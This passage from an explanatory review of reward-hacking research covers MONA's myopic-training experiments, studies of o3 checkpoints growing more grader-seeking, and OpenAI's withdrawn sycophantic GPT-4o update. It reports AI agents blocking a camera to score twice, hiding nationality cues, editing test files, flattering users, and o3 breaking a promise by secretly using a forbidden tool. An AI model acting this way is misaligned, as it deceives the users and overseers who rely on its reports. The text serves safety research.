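Both of these tasks have only two steps, so the horizon is either one step or the whole task. Farquhar and colleagues studied horizons in between with Camera Dropbox, a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point, each move subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves. The agent can keep the episode going and score with both boxes by pushing one in front of the camera.

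To calculate approval, the researchers first trained a separate policy on the correct reward, which penalises every box after the first. They approved each move according to how well that policy was expected to do from the resulting position. Blocking the camera earns no extra approval, because that policy would not exploit it. This method gives the overseer knowledge that a real overseer would lack, but every horizon used the same approval, so the comparison between horizons is still fair.

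An agent with a horizon of one step pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew towards the full 50 steps, hacking appeared first from some starting positions and then took over. A simple case shows why there is a threshold. Suppose the agent can push a box into the hole on move 6. Alternatively, it can block the camera by move 4, score on move 10 and score again on move 16. Without any approval, the two plans are worth:

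| Moves counted | Push in one box | Block the camera, then push in both |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 8 | 0.94 | −0.08 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 |

When 5 moves are counted, neither plan earns any reward, so the agent has no reason to do anything useful. When 8 or 12 are counted, the intended plan earns the most. Hacking earns the most only when the horizon is long enough to include the second box. Approval solves the problem in the 5-move case by rewarding progress before the box arrives.

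The researchers also varied the difficulty of the hack, using see-through boxes so that blocking the camera took one, two or three boxes. When the hack was harder, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. This supports the explanation, because the threshold rose with the length of the hack while the training method stayed the same.

Adding random noise to the approval narrowed the range of horizons at which the agent could do the task without hacking. The agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, while the horizon at which hacking began hardly changed. A workable range remained even with a lot of noise, and Lindner gave 5 to 15 steps as a rough example in his conversation with Filan. Random errors are probably easier to handle than consistent bias, because they are as likely to count against preparing a hack as in favour of it, whereas a biased overseer could reward the same preparation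 every time. Lindner agreed that consistent bias seems more dangerous, but the experiment did not test it.

A further run addresses the concern that myopic training simply changes a model less. The researchers took an agent that always hacked and trained it myopically using PPO. It stopped hacking and learned to push in one box, in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. If myopic training had left behaviour mostly unchanged, the agent would have kept hacking. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the change in incentive matters, although it comes from a toy game and not a language model.

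An agent with a longer horizon does not always earn more total reward. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts only the first step takes the first path and ends with 91. One that counts two steps compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. One that counts all three steps takes the first path. Farquhar and colleagues use a similar example to explain why they cannot prove that short horizons rule out hacking. If preparing a hack happens to look good in the short term, a myopic agent can learn to hack by accident.

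The training horizon is also different from the length of the task, since an agent can work for 100 steps after training that scored each step separately. *SpecBench* (2026) tested coding agents with different step limits and reported that the gap between success on the measured task and success on the real one grew from 26.4% at 10 steps to 57.8% at 100. Longer runs gave the agents more opportunity to exploit the measure, but the result does not show what a longer horizon in training would have taught them.

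### Manipulation within one step

Myopic training does nothing to prevent flattery, because a flattering reply is approved immediately and the theorem shows that the agent has an incentive to control that approval. The same is true of any false claim that the overseer believes immediately.

Ordinary RLHF usually treats a whole response as one step, and Lindner described it to Filan as more or less MONA already. The false arguments in the question-answering experiment and the therapy chatbot's encouragement of harmful behaviour each occurred within a single reply, so they arose under training that was already myopic in this sense. MONA could make a difference where training rewards early replies for later ratings, as in the conversations about risky actions.

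The programming task had a one-step hack too. Instead of solving the problem, the model could write a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. The length penalty discouraged this, since ten special cases of 30 characters each would incur a penalty of 0.6, against a maximum code reward of 1. But the researchers had to know about the hack to choose a penalty that worked against it. MONA is supposed to make this kind of patching unnecessary for multi-step hacks.

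They argue that one-step hacks are easier to find and fix, because a single action gives the model fewer ways to mislead and less chance to reach situations that people do not understand. None of their experiments tests this argument. In the study by Wen and colleagues, people who had the relevant passage still accepted most of the trained models' wrong answers on the questions used to measure false positives. Raters may therefore still miss many errors even if having fewer steps makes their job easier.

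The developer chooses how long a step is. A research agent could work for an hour or a day before anyone rates it. Longer steps let the agent find better strategies, but everything it does within a step counts towards the same reward, including any preparation for a hack. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the model could not do irreversible harm. In practice, the limit may be how much work the overseer can judge accurately.

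### Approval that depends on outcomes

Hacking returned when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on outcomes. They went back to the loan task, gave each summary to a frozen model that made the decision, and used the score of that decision as the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, and the agent could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions, but it learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. The frozen model's decisions varied with the tone, so changing the applicant's nationality again changed the decisions.

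In the theorem's terms, the path to approval now ran through a later state. The agent's horizon was one step, but the overseer's score counted the later reward in that step. An agent under ordinary training went through a similar stage in the original task. It first wrote summaries that would also have influenced a frozen model, and only later developed hints that worked better with its own decisions.

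An overseer can reward an action early by predicting its outcome, without observing it. Filan raised an objection from a 2020 essay by the researcher Richard Ngo, that someone who approves an action by imagining its results can be misled by what they imagine. If the overseer sees no connection between an early action and a later payoff, the action gets no special approval. An overseer who sees the whole plan, including the hack, rejects it. The danger arises when the overseer correctly predicts the payoff but not how the agent will get it.

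A prediction market could be in that position. Traders who bet on the score of a loan decision might notice a hidden hint about nationality and raise the price, without anyone telling the overseer why. Lindner accepted this example but expected human overseers to be in that position only rarely. All the overseers in the experiments were language models or calculations, so there is no evidence yet about how often human overseers would be in it.

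### Foresight or hindsight

The advice to keep outcomes out of the feedback seems to contradict the shopping experiment, where the chatbot's advice improved when it was rated after the purchase but got worse when it was rated before. Liang and colleagues favour rating in hindsight because a chatbot can distort a customer's expectations but not the simulated facts about the product.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that the flattery that hindsight corrects is a single-step problem, and that hindsight restores the incentive for multi-step hacking. For future systems more capable than people, they would not let outcomes influence approval and would use other methods to help overseers judge single steps.

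The two groups are worried about different failures:

| Behaviour | How it looks beforehand | Measured outcome | Feedback that rewards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False promise about a product | Good | Bad | Rating before the outcome |
| Hidden hint about nationality | Ordinary | Good | Rating based on the outcome |

Each kind of feedback discourages an undesirable behaviour that the other rewards. Which is better depends on whether the measured outcome reliably reflects what people want and whether the model can influence the measurement. The chatbot cannot change whether a television has 8K resolution. In the loan task, the outcome score rewarded the use of nationality, so any feedback that depended on the score passed this flaw on to the summary. In the programming task, the model could influence the measurement because it wrote the tests.

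The evidence for each method comes from tasks that suit it. The shopping chatbot had no way to tamper with the outcome, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for complex tasks with many stages. The test-writing model had a grader that could judge well enough in advance, and results would be worse with an overseer the model could easily fool.

Leaving out outcomes also limits performance. If the approval is the reward that an expert could expect to earn from the next position onwards, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the best myopic policy earns at least as much measured reward as the expert. At each step it chooses the action that would be best if the expert then took over, which is at least as good as the expert's own choice. The policy can therefore beat the expert, but it gets no credit for strategies whose value depends on later moves that the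 expert would not make. Their example is the 37th move of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Ordinary training can find such moves because winning at Go is a perfectly specified outcome. When they published, the researchers did not recommend MONA for existing systems, since monitoring could still catch most hacks.

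A single experiment could test both positions by having the shopping chatbot also write the checklist that the customer later uses to judge the product. Customers who rated the chatbot before the purchase would reward false promises, while those who rated it afterward would catch them unless the chatbot had learned to leave the missing feature off the checklist. The experiment would train one chatbot on each kind of rating and a third on approval of the checklist alone, followed by hindsight ratings of the purchase. Comparing the three would show whether each method can make up for the other's weaknesses.

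### A learned overseer and very short runs

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that knew the correct behaviour. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with something closer to a real overseer, which has to learn what to approve from examples. He also checked the original result against the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released:

| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval |
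|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the figures | Released data | Released data | New run |
| Training steps | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | 1,536 |
| Episodes with hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Episodes with the intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The first two columns show that the published contrast is very large. They confirm what the released data contain, but a new full-length run would show more. Heath did rerun the version of the game that computes the best policy directly, without a neural network.

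The third column is the best of his runs with a learned overseer. The overseer was a pair of simple classifiers. One estimated how likely a move was to come from an episode of intended behaviour, and the other how likely it was to come from a hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. The agent never hacked, but it failed to do the task in about 88% of episodes.

An agent this weak would hardly ever hack even if nothing discouraged it. The hack requires three steps, blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes, while the intended behaviour requires pushing in one box. If the agent managed each step independently 11.9% of the time, it would complete the hack in about 0.17% of episodes, or one in 600. One would therefore expect a rate of zero whether or not the approval discouraged hacking. Heath makes the more general point that an agent that fails at everything has no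 opportunity to hack.

His runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, roughly 300 to 1,300 times shorter than the original ones. If each step is one move in the game, as is usual with this software, 1,536 steps amount to about 31 full-length episodes. Optimisation pressure was therefore very low, and a rater can seem reliable early in training and fail much later, as happened with the mathematics judges. The learned overseer might fail in the same way once the agent had practised enough to find positions that the classifiers misjudge, or it might prove safe and useful. Short runs, most of them with a single seed, can't distinguish these possibilities.

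The most useful comparison would be ordinary training for the same 1,536 steps. If an agent trained this way also never hacked, the absence of hacking would be due to the length of the run rather than the overseer.

The overseer also had a classifier trained on labelled examples of hacking, so someone had already identified the hack. MONA is meant to work without that knowledge. A harder test would train the overseer only on how well ordinary moves advance the task, continue for a million steps, and measure hacking and success at many checkpoints.

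## OpenAI's models: successive o3 checkpoints and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's development work provides evidence from systems much closer to commercial use than a gridworld, but with fewer controls. One study followed o3, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, through a single run of reinforcement learning and measured how much its behaviour depended on what it believed its grader wanted. The other case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025 because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

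### Pleasing the grader and doing what users want

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Reward hacking does not require this, since a model can use a trick out of habit.

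Ordinary testing rarely reveals reward-seeking, because models that serve the user and models that serve the grader give the same answers as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals it. In one of the paper's examples, the user asked for an odd number, metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late o3 checkpoint chose to satisfy the grader. But a model can also act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed.

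### Teaching a model false beliefs

They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented texts set in a world where some false claim is true. For each claim, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The claims concerned the preferences of four "authorities":

- OpenAI's code grader
- the people who use AI coding assistants
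- OpenAI's leadership, standing in for the developer
- European Union law, which the researchers expected to matter least and used as a control

The preferences were about Python style: whether to build a list with a loop or a one-line "comprehension", whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let the program fail. None of these choices has a correct answer, so following one authority instead of another doesn't make a model's code worse. The documents described only what each authority preferred. If they had also described AI models following those preferences, the model might have copied that behaviour, and the experiment would then have measured imitation.

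Putting the claims in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might treat the claims as false or the prompt as a test. When the researchers tried prompts with this kind of conflict between grader and user, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code in the users' style.

Each model learned two opposed preferences, because teaching it about a single authority gave ambiguous results. A model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. In early experiments, for example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and started writing comprehensions. Documents that describe a grader who likes comprehensions and users who like loops force the model to choose between the two preferences.

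### Scoring which side a model takes

For each pair of authorities, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same model. In one, the grader G preferred feature f and the other authority D preferred the alternative. In the other copy, they swapped the preferences. With R for the share of responses that contain f, the score is

gap = logit R(G prefers f) − logit R(D prefers f)

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one that it sides with the other authority. A model that writes comprehensions 90% of the time whoever likes them scores zero, so its own taste drops out.

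The logarithm matters when a feature is already very common or very rare. A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, and so does a rise from 90% to about 93%. The second rise is much smaller in percentage points, mostly because there was less room to rise.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the largest shifts always favoured the authority that the model had learned to please. For example, swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed how often the grader-trained version used comprehensions by 81 percentage points.

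The version trained to please users did less well, still leaning slightly towards the grader on three of the four kinds of coding task when users and the grader conflicted. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and training had moved it towards users without fully reversing that preference. So the method seems better at detecting changes in a model than at establishing which authority the model puts first when its score is near zero.

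Models reliably reported the new beliefs when asked directly, but did not always recall them while programming. In some settings, recall stayed low even after the researchers changed the training to make the beliefs more prominent. A small gap can therefore mean either that the grader doesn't influence the model's behavior or that the model didn't recall the documents.

### Four checkpoints from one run

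The o3 checkpoints came from a run that trained capabilities without any safety training, so none of them is the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers took four checkpoints, from early to late in the run. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style features and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over the 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour trended upwards with training, whether the grader was paired against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The estimated probability that the gap grew from the first checkpoint to the last is 100% after rounding for all three pairs. For pairs without the grader, such as users against leadership, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

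The increase was clearest on short Python problems and on a task about broken promises, where the probability of an increase was at least 99% for every opponent of the grader. On coding tasks that included a moral dilemma, and on longer programming exercises, the change was smaller, and for some pairs it was uncertain or slightly negative. Poor recall of the documents may explain this, or those tasks may prompt less thought about grading.

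### Promises broken for the grader

Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other set, the leadership wanted the task finished and the grader rewarded honesty. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete its assignment. The researchers ran this on the earliest and latest checkpoints, with about 300 attempts per condition:

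| Checkpoint | Breaks promise: grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The last column applies the scoring formula to the published rates. Swapping the beliefs roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by 68 at the late one. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could avoid trouble only by falsifying a report to a regulator.

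When the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint broke fewer promises than the early one (9% against 24%), so more training did not always increase dishonesty. A developer who compared the two checkpoints in an obvious test of honesty might have concluded that training had made the model more trustworthy.

In one attempt, the late checkpoint recalled from the documents that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader ran unit tests, which would fail unless the checkpoint edited the file. It promised never to use the tool, then used it without telling the user. The researchers picked this example for its clarity, and many attempts are probably less explicit.

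The rates also depend on the documents used for fine-tuning. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its rate before fine-tuning, probably because so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. At the late checkpoint, documents in which the grader rewarded finishing left the rate close to where it had started. The late model was therefore already breaking most of its promises before fine-tuning, and learning that the grader rewarded honesty lowered the rate.

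### Greater ability as an alternative explanation

Later checkpoints are more capable, which could widen the gap even if the model's priorities stay the same. Suppose the gap equals m(g − d), where g and d are the weights the model gives to the grader and to the other authority, and m is how reliably it applies the documents to the task. If g − d stays at 1, raising m from 0.5 to 2 raises the gap from 0.5 to 2.

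The pairs without the grader are a partial check on this. If a model gives users and the leadership equal weight, the gap between them stays at zero whatever m is, so a flat line would prove little. The gap between users and EU law is more useful. If a model gives users more weight than an invented regulation, that gap should have grown if the model had only become better at using what it read, but it changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, or recalled them more often because they reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither adequately explained the results.

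Every checkpoint read the same documents, so differences in how persuasive the documents were cannot explain the trend, though they could still bias the absolute scores. The results therefore support the claim that o3 came to favour the grader more over the run better than they support any claim about how much it favoured the grader at a given point. There was also only one run, of one model family.

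Other evidence supports this. OpenAI researchers found that "metagaming", their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside a task's own scenario, increased over the same o3 run. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5 represented more and less hackable training environments differently, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's internal representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This intervention is more direct than fine-tuning on documents because it acts on the representation itself.

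### What the o3 study leaves out

The flattery, false product claims and persuasive wrong answers in the earlier experiments could all have come from habits that happened to earn high ratings. The o3 result is harder to explain that way, because the same checkpoint, given the same task, kept or broke its promise depending on what it had learned about the grader. This is evidence that the model represents its grader and acts on that representation, which is a large part of what people mean by intent. The result does not show whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification, because the definition of reward-seeking covers both.

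The study varied the amount of training but not how easily the grader could be exploited. All four checkpoints come from one training sequence, with no parallel run under a better grader. Reward-seeking might grow even under a perfect grader, because working out what the grader checks would still help a model score well. The upward trend therefore can't be attributed to the grader's weaknesses. Those weaknesses determine how much harm a reward-seeking model does. Under a perfect grader, it would behave well as long as it believed it was being graded.

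Two other models in the study learned from graders with a known flaw. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks where the model could earn reward by editing the files that contained the tests. Both learned to do so. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to these models and to the originals:

| Model | Average shift towards the grader, original | After training with editable tests |
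|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These are shifts in the use of comprehensions on short Python problems, averaged over the grader's three opponents. The synthetic documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something more general than that one trick. But the comparison is between a model with this training and one without it. Reinforcement learning on the same tasks with locked test files might also have increased the shift, so isolating the flaw's effect would require a control trained that way.

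Anthropic came closer to varying the quality of the tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. This "Hacker Opus" cheated on many graded tasks. On safety tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the regular model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do things it otherwise refused when they told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. Misbehaviour that appears only when a model expects a grade fits reward-seeking well. To show that the bad environments caused this, and not the extra training, the researchers would need to compare it with a model given an equal amount of training on sound environments.

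### Why variety may favour reward-seeking

Training on a wide range of tasks may encourage reward-seeking, which works on nearly all of them, even if it discourages tricks that work on only one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for separating and measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, wrote the paper and verified the framework empirically across reinforcement-learning pipelines. One of its predictions is that, with the amount of computation fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

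A simple count shows why this could happen. Suppose that each environment has its own trick, which the model tries in 1% of attempts there, and that reward-seeking appears in 0.1% of attempts everywhere. Both always earn the reward. With 10,000 attempts divided equally among the environments, training reinforces each strategy this many times:

| Number of environments | Each local trick | Reward-seeking |
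|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 |

Reward-seeking gets more reinforcement than any local trick once there are more than ten environments, because each trick starts out ten times as common. If reward-seeking were ten times rarer at the start, it would take more than a hundred environments. An earlier mathematical toy model, described in the forum post *Physics of RL*, gave a similar result. However rare reward-seeking was at the start, it dominated after training if the environments were varied enough. The boundary between the cases where it dominated and those where it didn't was nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

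The count assumes that reinforcement in one environment carries over completely to the others. It also applies to any general skill, such as arithmetic or careful reading, that helps in many environments, so variety should favour those skills too. Whether reward-seeking is reinforced more than these skills depends on how often the model tries each and how much reward each earns. The behavioural selection model published by Redwood Research also centres on these two factors.

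Counting reinforcement does not cover everything that training does. The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, divides the change in a trait's average into two parts. With z for the trait, w for the factor by which training multiplies a response's probability, and w̄ for the average of w,

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The first term is selection. If w is e^(βr), it is the covariance formula of Shapira and colleagues. The second term, transmission, accounts for any change Δz in the trait of a given response. Training cannot change whether a given response contains a certain word, but it can change how strongly that response activates a feature inside the network, because it alters the network.

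Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on such internal features while training a small model on school mathematics. They measured the features at the network's twelfth layer and trained only the layers after it, so Δz was zero and any change had to come from selection. In three runs of 20 training steps, features that initially correlated with correct answers tended to become more active, and the equation tracked the changes accurately. The initial correlation indicated the direction of the change but not its size, partly because correlations shift as the model learns. A forecast of reward-seeking from an early checkpoint would have the same weakness.

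Researchers could test the prediction about variety directly by training copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, with the same amount of compute for each copy, and then measuring each copy's gap in favour of the grader. The o3 checkpoints cannot be used for this test because they differ in how much training they had.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on whether real users liked its responses. It periodically updated the model in ChatGPT, and each update combined several changes to the training. Reinforcement learning used many reward signals, which also covered correctness, helpfulness and safety. The weight on each signal affected how the model behaved.

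OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. To please users, the new version not only complimented them but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

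OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explained that the update had combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

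Later retellings were somewhat less cautious about the cause. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, blames the thumbs-up signal for weakening the other rewards. OpenAI had blamed the combined effect of the update's changes and given the user ratings as one example of those changes.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's standard evaluations before release generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

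OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the results with the current version's. These users seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched it despite the testers' doubts.

The A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Training had already used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, so the test was likely to give a good result whether the model had become more useful or only more agreeable. Similarly, average satisfaction in the simulated chatbot experiment did not reveal harm. OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and now treats behavioural problems as a reason to block a launch.

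### Which change was responsible

The episode is before-and-after evidence. Its advantages over the simulations are that it involved real users and a commercial model, and the change in behaviour was large enough that OpenAI reversed the update within days. But OpenAI made several changes at once, and neither of its accounts includes sycophancy measurements for the two versions or a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up signal.

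Restoring the old version undid every change at once, so it does not help identify the cause. Testing each change alone might not have identified it either. Suppose the main reward signal scores a frank reply 0.3 higher than an agreeable one, while user ratings score the agreeable reply 0.5 higher. One change gives user ratings 20% of the total weight, and another, such as new training data, reduces the frank reply's lead on the main signal from 0.3 to 0.1. With either change alone, the frank reply still scores higher overall, but with both, the agreeable reply scores 0.02 higher.

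| Version | Advantage of the agreeable reply |
|---|---|
| Neither change | −0.30 |
| User ratings only | 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.14 |
| Other change only | −0.10 |
| Both changes | 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.1 = +0.02 |

Either change alone leaves the frank reply ahead, but the two together put the agreeable reply slightly ahead, and training then reinforces it. User ratings are only part of the cause in this example. OpenAI similarly described changes that looked beneficial individually but tipped the balance in combination.

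It is also unclear how much users were misled. Some, like the simulated therapy users, may have rewarded validation because they wanted it, while others may not have realised that the model had endorsed a bad plan. OpenAI's first remedy was to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This helps if users come to regret the advice, but less if they grow emotionally dependent on the chatbot, since they may remain satisfied.

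OpenAI could answer some of these questions with material it probably has. Scoring the A/B test's conversations for sycophancy would measure the effect of the whole update on comparable groups of users. OpenAI often tests individual changes before combining them, so it may also have models trained with each change alone. With three changes, a complete comparison needs eight versions, one for every combination. To isolate the effect of the weakness in user ratings, OpenAI would need one more version, trained on careful reviewers' ratings of the same replies, with the same weight that the user ratings had.
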